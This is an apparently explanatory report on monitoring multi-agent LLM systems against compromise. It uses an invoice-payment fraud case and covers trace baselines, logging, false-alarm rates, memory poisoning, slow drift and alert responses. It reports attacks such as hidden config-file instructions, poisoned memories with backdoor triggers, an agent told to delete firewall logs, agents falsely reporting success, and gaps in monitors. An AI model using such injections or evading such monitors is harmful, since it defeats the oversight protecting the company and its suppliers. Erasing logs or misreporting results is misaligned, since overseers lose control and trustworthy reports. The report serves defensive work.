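| Qwen3-235B | 92% | 97% | 88% | 93% |
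| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86% | 94% | 99% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 93% | 77% | 71% |

The figures below show how many of the 150 anomalies of each type a model caught with TraceAegis. The numbers in brackets show how many the same model caught when it judged the traces without TraceAegis.

| Model | Clinic: unfamiliar sequence | Clinic: wrong content | Purchasing: unfamiliar sequence | Purchasing: wrong content |
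|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 141 (120) | 148 (113) | 150 (143) | 130 (84) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 142 (113) | 149 (120) | 150 (134) | 130 (13) |
| Qwen3-235B | 142 (120) | 148 (124) | 150 (140) | 129 (86) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 140 (96) | 142 (79) | 150 (48) | 109 (69) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 143 (135) | 137 (93) | 150 (64) | 64 (40) |

In purchasing, TraceAegis caught every unfamiliar sequence whichever model it used. Wrong content in a familiar sequence was harder to detect, and TraceAegis missed more than half of those cases when using Gemma. That column is the most relevant to the invoice company, because the Northfield payment was a familiar sequence with a false value.

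The improvement came from catching more anomalies. Four of the five models were more precise on purchasing traces without TraceAegis, because they raised fewer alarms. Judging from the accuracy figures, about half the test traces were abnormal, and TraceAegis wrongly flagged roughly 3% to 8% of the normal ones with its two best models. Precision would be much lower in a company where nearly all traces are normal.

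Splitting traces into units at different levels mattered more than the constraints. Without the levels, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B. Removing the constraints but keeping the levels reduced the scores only to 0.908 and 0.892. In one case without the levels, the model merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into one muddled rule.

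Liu and colleagues then tried TraceAegis on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities. It caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies, or 94%. In one attack, text hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before running its final checks. They give no false-alarm rate for this test, so it shows the method can detect attacks on a production agent but not whether false alarms would be rare enough for staff to tolerate.

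The method also discards some useful information. Suppose a compromised Reader agent looks up all 200 suppliers while handling one invoice. TraceAegis could split that trace into 200 units, each with a familiar sequence, and its rules don't count the units. A company that uses this approach should record data volumes separately.

TraceAegis could have caught the Northfield fraud if the company's earlier account changes had always included a recorded phone check, because a change without one would have been an unfamiliar sequence. If staff had often skipped the call, the fraudulent change would have looked normal. New traces can add permitted patterns to TraceAegis but cannot remove old ones, so an unnoticed fraud in the historical data would also make a similar fraud look normal later.

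### A short baseline for the invoice system

The invoice company could start with six kinds of event. The right-hand column describes what normal might look like after a few months.

| Event | What to record | Normal pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Account change | Old and new numbers, the source, who confirmed the change and how | About twenty a year, each after a phone check |
| Payment | Payee, account, amount, invoice, and the memory entry that supplied the account | An account already used for that supplier, and the amount on the invoice |
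| Tool call | Agent role, copy and version, tool, time, and whether a check refused the call | The Reader agent opens emails but never requests payments |
| Message | Sender, recipient, size and time, including connections outside the approved channel | Reader to Records, and Records to Payment |
| Grant of authority | Who gave it, who received it, its limits and its expiry | One payment grant per invoice |
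| Finished invoice | Supplier records read, model calls, tokens and time taken | One supplier's records, and a few dozen model calls |

The memory entry in the payment row is the most important field because it links back to the email. The version field matters because a new model or a rewritten prompt can change an agent's behaviour without any attack. All six rows depend on the separate agent identities described earlier.

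Most of these records are small. Maintaining the links takes the most work, because each agent's software has to pass identifiers along with the data. A developer can build this into a new system with fairly little effort, but adding it later means changing every point where one agent hands something to another.

### One agent, a pair or the whole workflow

A baseline can describe one running copy of an agent, a role, a pair of agents or a whole workflow. Smaller units make a single compromised agent easier to spot, but each has less history. With five copies of each agent, one copy handles about 40 invoices a day and would need about a month to produce as many normal traces as Liu and colleagues generated for each of their agents. The five together would need a week.

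Grouping by role also lets the company compare copies with one another. If one Reader agent looks up thirty suppliers for an invoice and the other four look up one each, that copy deserves attention. But a false entry in the shared memory store can affect all five copies at once. They would still behave alike, so the company would also need to compare them with their own past behaviour.

A baseline of messages between each pair of agents would reveal the Reader agent writing directly to the Payment agent, even when each agent's tool calls look ordinary. In a large system, though, most pairs would exchange too few messages to establish what is normal. A written list of permitted pairs would be a better way to catch unexpected messages, with a baseline only for the busiest pairs.

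Yang and colleagues argue for treating the complete execution as the unit of analysis, because every exchange can be valid while the whole is unsafe. Northfield fits that description, but an execution needs a defined start and end. Many logs group events by session. The false email arrived in one session and the payment went out in another, two weeks later, so a baseline of sessions would split the fraud across two records. Grouping events by the data they involve works better. If every stored account number has an identifier, the company can collect all the events that wrote, read or used that number, however far apart they were.

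Whole workflows vary more than single steps, since one invoice may go straight through while another involves three queries and a credit note. A baseline of complete workflows therefore needs more examples, or has to split the workflows into stable parts, as TraceAegis does. For the invoice company, a baseline for each role would cover everyday tool calls, and the company could use baselines of complete workflows only for account changes and payments.

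### Full content or metadata

Metadata records which agent called which tool, when, and how much text passed through, but not the content itself. It takes little storage and exposes little, but the company's most important facts are values inside the content.

Common logging software records mostly metadata by default. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for how programs record their own operation. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provide fields for an agent's name, identifier and version, its model, the conversation and the number of tokens, but message text is optional. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a tool's name is recommended, but its arguments and results are recorded only if someone opts in. A log that follows these defaults would show that the Payment agent made a payment, but not the account or the amount.

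These conventions are still changing. Wang (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August. They now also cover memory operations. The company should record which version each log uses, because otherwise a renamed field could look like a change in the agents' behaviour.

OpenTelemetry gives three reasons for leaving content out by default: storage costs, regulation, and the need for different access rules for operational data and users' data. Storage grows quickly because the field for a model's input holds the chat history sent with that call, so an agent that makes twenty calls may log the same opening email twenty times.

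Logging reduces privacy because it can copy protected information into a less protected place. For example, if only two finance employees can open the supplier inbox but every developer can read the traces, any email copied into the traces is visible to every developer. Tool results may also put passwords or access tokens in the log. If a language model checks the logs for attacks, it will also read any hidden instructions in them and may follow them.

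An investigation would be very difficult without any stored content. After Northfield complains, an employee needs to see the email, the Reader agent's summary and the change that followed. Metadata can show that the email contained 900 characters, but not whether the Reader agent copied the account number correctly or invented it. Stored content also lets the company test a new detector on old events.

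OpenTelemetry's conventions describe three arrangements:

- **Record no content.** This is the default, and suits a system in which no value inside the text would matter later.
- **Put the content in the trace.** This suits testing, or a system whose log storage already meets the privacy rules.
- **Store the content elsewhere and put a reference in the trace.** OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, because the separate store can have its own access rules.

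The third arrangement fits the invoice company best, with an exception for the few values that direct money. The company's detector needs to compare account numbers but not display them. The software can replace each number with a fingerprint computed with a secret key, so that equal numbers have equal fingerprints. The key is necessary because an intruder could otherwise compute the fingerprint of every possible account number and look for a match. Amounts can stay readable, since they reveal less and the detector has to compare their size.

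The company also has to decide how long to keep the text. Deleting emails and summaries after thirty days would protect privacy, but Northfield might not complain until two months after the false email arrived. Keeping the content for a few months would be a reasonable compromise, and the company could keep the much smaller metadata for years.

### One central observer or several local ones

A local observer runs beside one agent and can see steps that never leave that agent's machine, such as a search of private notes. It can also react quickly and keep sensitive text on the machine. But in the Northfield case, each local observer would see only one step, and each step looks proper on its own.

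A central observer can connect those events. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that logs kept in separate places rarely give full visibility, and recommend a unified audit log of exchanges between agents. Yang and colleagues agree that a broader view can improve detection, but point out that it concentrates sensitive data and control in one place. They list the monitoring service among the components an attacker might take over. An attacker who did so could read every supplier's details and suppress the alarm for a false payment.

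Placing a central observer at a gateway is convenient because it requires few changes to the agents, but the observer can record only what passes through the gateway. Wang, writing for TrueFoundry, which sells such a gateway, says that planning, local searches and calls that bypass the gateway must each be recorded separately. TraceAegis has the same limitation because gateway logs are its only source. If the Records agent updates its memory through a local database, the crucial account change might never reach the detector.

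The company can combine the two by having local software collect events and send only metadata, fingerprints and identifiers to a central log. The full text stays in separate stores until an investigator needs it. The central observer can then follow an account number without receiving every email. This requires all the agents to use the same identifiers, which is harder when one of them belongs to a supplier.

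The agents should not be able to change either record. The Australian guidance describes a malicious insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because it has broad access. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete records. In the invoice system, a separate program could record each tool call as it passes, so that the log does not depend on an agent's account of its work.

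The agencies also recommend several independent monitors that check one another. The bank's list of payments already serves as one, since neither the agents nor the company's logging software can alter it. Comparing that list with the trace each evening would expose a payment that the Payment agent made without leaving a record.

Observers can work at different speeds. Yang and colleagues note that prevention requires intervening before the harm becomes irreversible, so a check beside the Payment agent has to finish before the bank accepts the instruction. A central observer that takes an hour to connect events would be too slow to do this, but it would have had two weeks to notice that one email had changed Northfield's account.

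## How reliably does a departure from the baseline reveal a compromised agent?

Unusual behaviour is often harmless. A supplier may send three invoices at once, or a slow website may make an agent repeat a search. Attackers compromise very few runs (a run is one task from start to finish), so even a good detector can raise far more false alarms than real ones.

### A worked example

For illustration, suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, one of which is compromised, and its detector catches 90% of compromised runs and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. Each day, the detector will flag about 100 normal runs and, on average, 0.9 compromised ones. Less than 1% of its alerts will therefore come from a real attack.

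In general, if *p* is the share of runs that are compromised, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of normal runs it flags, the share of alarms that are real is

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, reducing the false-alarm rate *f* helps much more than increasing the detection rate *d*. A detector that caught every compromise would still raise 100 false alarms for each real one. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would bring the ratio down to 56. Overlooking the effect of a tiny *p* is known as the base-rate fallacy, a term that *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, also uses.

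The company could watch a narrower task, where normal runs are more alike and the detector would raise fewer false alarms. It could also run a second check on each alarm. In the table, the narrower task is assumed to cut false alarms to 0.1% of runs, and the second check is assumed to confirm 90% of real alarms and 5% of false ones.

| Arrangement | False alarms a day | Compromises caught a day | False alarms for each real one |
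|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 100 | 0.9 | 111 |
| Narrower task | 10 | 0.9 | 11 |
| Second check | 5 | 0.81 | 6 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.6 |

The second check also rejects some real alarms, so the company catches 81% of compromises instead of 90%. The gain depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both flag long runs, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms.

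The number of alarms matters as well as the ratio of false alarms to real ones. The invoice company handles only 200 invoices a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate means two false alarms a day. If it suffers one fraud a year, it will investigate over 500 false alarms for each real one, but two short checks a day are manageable. It could do better by raising an alarm only when a supplier's account changes. This would produce about twenty alarms a year and catch any fraud that depends on a recorded change of account.

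### Rates measured in experiments

Published tests rarely reflect how uncommon attacks are. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' traces, including the one for TraceAegis. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

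They then tested their own detectors, one of which scored a hijacked session higher than a normal one 88% of the time. But when 2% of sessions were hijacked, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The ratio ranged from about 8 to 25, depending on how many normal sessions were hard to distinguish from attacks. If one session in 10,000 were hijacked, the same error rates would produce about 2,500 false alerts for every true one.

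A language model can do better than static rules. In *StepShield* (2026), a language-model judge caught 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of normal ones. Because 8.1% of the test runs were rogue, 60% of its alerts were correct, compared with 9% for a set of static rules. But if only one run in 10,000 were compromised, the judge would raise nearly 600 false alerts for each correct one.

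A false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per call or per episode. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe designed to detect the moment when an agent gives in and leaks information. A threshold meant to flag 5% of the agent's calls flagged at least one call in 59% of episodes. When the researchers set the threshold so that the probe would halt at most 5% of innocent episodes, it caught only 26% of the leaking episodes by the first leak. A company that stops a whole workflow after one flag should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate per workflow.

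A strict limit on false alarms can stop a detector from raising any alerts. *PrefixGuard* (2026) set its monitors' thresholds to flag at most about 10% of successful runs, and 25 of the 48 monitors never raised an alert. Successful runs had reached the highest risk score so often that alerting even at that score would have exceeded the limit.

Detectors with low precision can still help people decide what to read first. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that wrongly report success. Reviewing the 10% of runs that its detector flagged would reveal 72% of these failures, compared with 13% for the strongest language-model judge. Half the flagged runs were false alarms, so the paper recommends using the detector to sort runs for review, not to trigger action automatically. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and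 Attribution*, reach the same conclusion. Both studies concern ordinary failures, which are much more common than attacks.

### When normal behaviour changes

If the invoice company gives the Reader agent a new prompt, the agent's sequence of tool calls may change suddenly. The detector will then produce many false alarms, or staff will raise its threshold and miss real attacks.

New tools cause problems for detectors that learn from tool names. Abbasi and colleagues found that the ranking of some detectors reversed when fewer than about half the tool calls used tools from the training data, so a company could have chosen the wrong one. Hiding some tool names during training largely prevented this. However, detectors trained on synthetic traces did no better than chance on recorded runs from a different benchmark, AgentDojo. A language-model monitor trained on neither benchmark ranked the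 AgentDojo runs well. But with an open model and the monitor's standard decision rule, over 90% of its alerts would be false if 2% of sessions were attacks.

The company may not know that anything has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), the same test of GPT-4o found a strong effect in May 2026 and none in June, even though the model name included a fixed date. According to the paper, a silent update is the only plausible explanation, although this is a single case.

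Outside tools can change in the same way. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same calls to tools on 16 servers over several weeks. Seven tools gave different results, although no server's reported version number changed. Recording version numbers is therefore necessary but not enough. The company should also regularly repeat a few standard requests and compare the answers.

An agent's memory can also change its behaviour. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) gave agents the same test tasks after different amounts of stored history, with no attacker involved. Violations caused by memory became more common as the history grew. A baseline from the Records agent's first month may therefore be a poor match for its behaviour in the second year, even if nobody has changed its model, prompt or tools.

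### Attacks that move slowly

A baseline that updates itself can also learn an attack as normal. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when a supplier's monthly bill is more than 10% above the previous month's. Someone who controls Northfield's billing raises its usual £8,000 bill by 8% a month. No bill triggers the alarm, but after a year Northfield is charging about £20,100. A detector that compared each bill with the original £8,000, with the same 10% limit, would have raised an alarm at the second increase.

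Security engineers knew about this problem long before language models. Lecture slides from SRI, a research institute, describe it in NIDES, an early intrusion detection system that updated its user profiles daily and gave older data less weight. An intruder could defeat these profiles by slowly shifting their behaviour to a new norm or by gradually widening the range that counted as normal. The slides suggest comparing users with a group, testing for trends, and adding rules that forbid some actions outright. For Northfield, a trend test could compare this month's bill with the one a year earlier.

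Gradual attacks on agents can also happen quickly. *AgentLAB* (2026) tested attacks that steer an agent over several turns of conversation, and found that the number of turns mattered more than the number of attempts to refine the attack. Against the open model Qwen-3, one kind of attack reached about 90% success by the third turn. A detector that looks for trends over weeks would miss a change that happens within three turns.

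Researchers at the universities of Regina and Calgary studied the timing of attacks in 2,614 simulated trajectories, each a multi-step attack on an agent with memory. One of them describes the work in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* (2026). The study covered four types of attack, which the article names without defining. In the invoice system, they might look like this:

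- **Chain poisoning:** a false account number leads the agent to write further false notes, which then support one another.
- **Policy rewriting:** a stored rule changes to say that regular suppliers need no phone check.
- **Backdoor triggering:** a hostile memory has no effect until a particular event, such as an invoice above £5,000.
- **Slow drift:** a series of small changes makes the agent gradually less careful about confirmations.

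Checks of individual steps could miss slow drift and backdoor triggering until their effects appeared in later interactions. According to the longer version of the article, published by the technology site Stuff, some attacks also looked more worrying at one stage and less so at the next before they developed. An agent that returns to normal after a suspicious week may therefore still be compromised.

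The researchers conclude that security tests should follow agents across many interactions. The delay in the Northfield fraud supports this, since a test on the day of the false email would find no harmful action. However, the article gives no detection rates and describes only attacks, so it is unclear how many false alarms a detector would raise if it followed whole trajectories of normal work.

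### Harm that looks ordinary

Some attacks, like the Northfield fraud, produce almost no unusual behaviour. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) tested its defence against related attacks, which build a harmful operation from tool calls that each look harmless. These attacks took 3.4 turns on average and up to 24.

Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, found a recognisable pattern in one kind of memory attack on agents that look up where to send information by calling a visible memory tool. For the attack to succeed, the agent had to recall a stored fact and then send an email, a sequence that rarely appeared in sessions where no data leaked. This sequence would be a good alarm for agents that seldom look up recipients in memory, but it would not help the invoice company, because every legitimate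 payment also begins by recalling an account number.

*DriftGuard* (2026) instead measures how much each retrieved memory contributed to a change in the agent's behaviour. It cites attacks that disguise hostile records as technical facts or split them into harmless-looking fragments, which a check of the text alone may miss. But a strong contribution does not prove an attack, because the account number in Northfield's record should determine where the money goes whether the number is true or false.

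In such cases, a policy check on the account number protects the company better, and it needs no baseline.

### Finding the step that went wrong

An alarm is more useful if it identifies the step where the problem began. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to do this. They took correct runs from areas such as coding, mathematics and web navigation, inserted an error at a chosen step, and had another model continue from there. This produced 63,484 runs, half of them normal, with a known location for every error. The errors included wrong reasoning or actions, wasteful repetition, and carrying on when a task was impossible or already finished.

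TrajAD detected errors with a precision of 82.9% and a recall of 82.5%. It identified the exact faulty step in 53.75% of cases, compared with 3% to 9% for untrained models. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right step number and roughly described the error, because models could otherwise score about 71.5% on location without finding the real problem. In an area absent from its training data, TrajAD's location score was 38.25%, although it detected errors almost as well as a version trained on that area.

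These are good results for locating mistakes, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues did not test attacks. Half the test runs were normal, so the precision and recall imply that TrajAD wrongly flagged roughly one normal run in six. At that rate, 10,000 normal runs a day would produce about 1,700 false alarms.

Scores for locating the step where a run went wrong can also be inflated. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time in their comparisons. The researchers who labelled many of those failures had placed the error where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. The rule's accuracy fell to near chance on failures where replaying the run could confirm the decisive step. Liu, Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by favouring steps in the middle of a run.

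*AgentForesight* (2026) tested the same skill in multi-agent systems. Its small trained model identified the right step in 59.5% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 2.4% of safe ones. The strongest general-purpose model identified the right step in 54.0% of unsafe runs but raised false alarms on 43.2% of safe ones. Specialised training seems to help most with recognising normal work.

TrajAD proposes that an agent return to the point before the error and try again instead of restarting the task. Retrying would not fix the Northfield fraud, because the Payment agent would find the same false account number in memory.

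### Rules first, then a language model

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, built a version of the two-check arrangement. Ordinary code checks each action an agent is about to take against a set of rules. Some rules match a single action, such as a command that deletes files, and others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. If a rule matches, a language model reads the recent trace and judges the action harmless, suspicious or malicious before it can run. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones block the action and shut down the agent.

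Another language model improved the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, using examples of missed attacks and false alarms. The researchers then tested the system on 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, 81 of them unsafe.

| Arrangement | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Model audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model audits every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
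| Original rules select actions | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Improved rules select actions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The improved rules cut the cost by 69% and halved the false alarms, but missed about nine more unsafe runs in every hundred. In five of the ten runs that only the full audit caught, the rules never passed on the action that revealed the attack. Two of those actions were browser clicks, which the trace recorded by element number, without showing what the agent had clicked.

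The 5.9% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it represents only four of the 68 safe runs in the test. On a separate validation set, the same system wrongly flagged 24.2% of safe runs. Even at 5.9%, a company with 10,000 safe runs a day would have about 590 false alarms, each of which would shut down an agent.

The auditor was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and its provider's safety filter also contributed to the detection rate by accident. The filter sometimes refused to process a trace with harmful content, and Zhang and colleagues counted every refusal as a detection. Without refusals, the detection rate could fall as low as 55.6%. Treating a refusal as an alarm is sensible, but a harmless trace can also cause a refusal, in one case because the task contained the word "silently".

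They also ran two small multi-agent systems in which an attacker tried to obtain a secret key or destroy a data store. The combined system caught all 20 attacks, wrongly flagged none of 20 normal runs, and used over 80% fewer tokens than a full audit. The researchers say that future tests should include legitimate sensitive operations, which suggests that these normal runs lacked them and were probably easier to tell apart from attacks. The invoice company's normal work is mostly such operations. A rule that selected every payment for audit would save little auditing, while one that selected only payments to new accounts would call the auditor about twenty times a year.

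### Fixed, rolling and versioned baselines

The company also has to decide how its baseline should change. A fixed baseline stays the same until someone replaces it, a rolling one continually incorporates recent behaviour, and a versioned one is specific to a particular combination of model, prompt and tools.

| Baseline | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Slow changes remain visible | False alarms increase as genuine work changes |
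| Rolling | It adapts to new suppliers and busy seasons | It can learn an attack as normal |
| Versioned | It compares an agent with others of the same version | Each new version starts with little history, and unannounced changes go unnoticed |

For the invoice system, versioned baselines suit tool calls and messages, because those change abruptly when the software does. A rolling baseline is adequate for the number of invoices per day. The company should also keep some fixed reference points, such as each supplier's confirmed account and its bills from a year ago, to help it detect slow changes.

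*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict procedure for a new model version. The company suspends the agent, discards the old baseline, builds a new one in a controlled test and reinstates the agent only if it passes. Agents in the two highest risk tiers get no exemptions. The procedure is safe but disruptive, and a company can follow it only if it knows that the model has changed. The invoice company could keep the old version working during the test if the supplier still offers it.

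Replaying old cases can make up for some of the missing history. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a permanent set of cases and a fresh set, and measuring how often the old and new versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, refusing or authorising an action. If 15 of 500 saved cases differ, the rate is 3% and someone should inspect those 15. Some differences may be chance, since one study cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* found that the same version gave different results 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. The measure also misses changes in content. If both versions authorise a payment but to different accounts, it counts no difference, so the company has to compare the account numbers as well.

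A new baseline should come from runs with a known good result. Naagarajan and Streif build theirs only from runs whose success is confirmed by later outcomes. The invoice company could use invoices that suppliers have acknowledged as paid. Northfield would never have acknowledged the fraudulent payment, so that run would stay out of the baseline. The drawback is that each run may not be usable for several weeks.

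Neither the agents nor the detector should alone approve an update to the baseline. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) attacked a defence that writes new rules after observing harmful behaviour. The researchers showed it a real attack, without touching its memory, and this led it to write a rule that still blocked the original attacks but also caused a lasting loss of service. A baseline that learns automatically from alarms could fail similarly.

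*Nautilus Compass* (2026) has users label alerts as true or false, then tests the old and proposed references on the same cases before an update. At the invoice company, a finance manager should decide whether a new pattern is legitimate, because a security engineer may not know how suppliers normally bill. The engineer should check where the data came from and whether the new baseline still detects old attacks, including the Northfield fraud. Whoever changed the agent's prompt should not be the only approver, and the company should keep the previous baseline in case the new one contains an attack.

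### Responding to an alert

The right response depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and whether the company can undo the harm. The delays in the table are estimates for the invoice system.

| Response | Delay before it protects the company | Disruption if the alarm is false | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the alert | Until someone reads the log, perhaps a day | None | The harm may already have happened, so the company has to be able to undo it |
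| Ask a person | None if the payment waits for the answer | One payment is late by minutes or a day | Prevents a false payment if the person checks properly |
| Restrict the agent | Seconds | Some work waits, but the agent can continue the rest | Prevents further harm that needs the removed permission |
| Stop the workflow | Seconds | All invoices wait, and staff may have to repair half-finished work | Prevents further harm by these agents, but does not recover money already sent |

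Logging suits actions that the company can reverse, such as moving an email to the wrong folder. It is a poor response to an unusual payment, because the bank may be unable to recover the money by the next morning. Asking a person to approve the payment works only if the system holds it until they answer. If the system pays after ten minutes without an answer, an attacker can act at night, when nobody is likely to reply.

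False alarms limit the use of stronger responses. In the example with 10,000 runs, 100 false alarms at ten minutes each would take almost 17 hours of staff time a day. If each one stopped the whole workflow for ten minutes, it would be down for most of the day. An attacker could also trigger alarms deliberately to stop the company paying anyone.

A restriction can often be narrow enough to avoid this. When a payment goes to a new account, the company can hold all payments to that account and let the Payment agent keep paying other suppliers. If an agent requests a permission that its role never needs, the company can suspend that copy and leave the other four working. Stopping everything makes sense when several agents behave strangely at once, or when the shared memory store may contain false entries that staff have not yet traced.

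The company should hold the Northfield payment until an employee has made the phone check. If the change is genuine, Northfield gets its £8,000 a day late.
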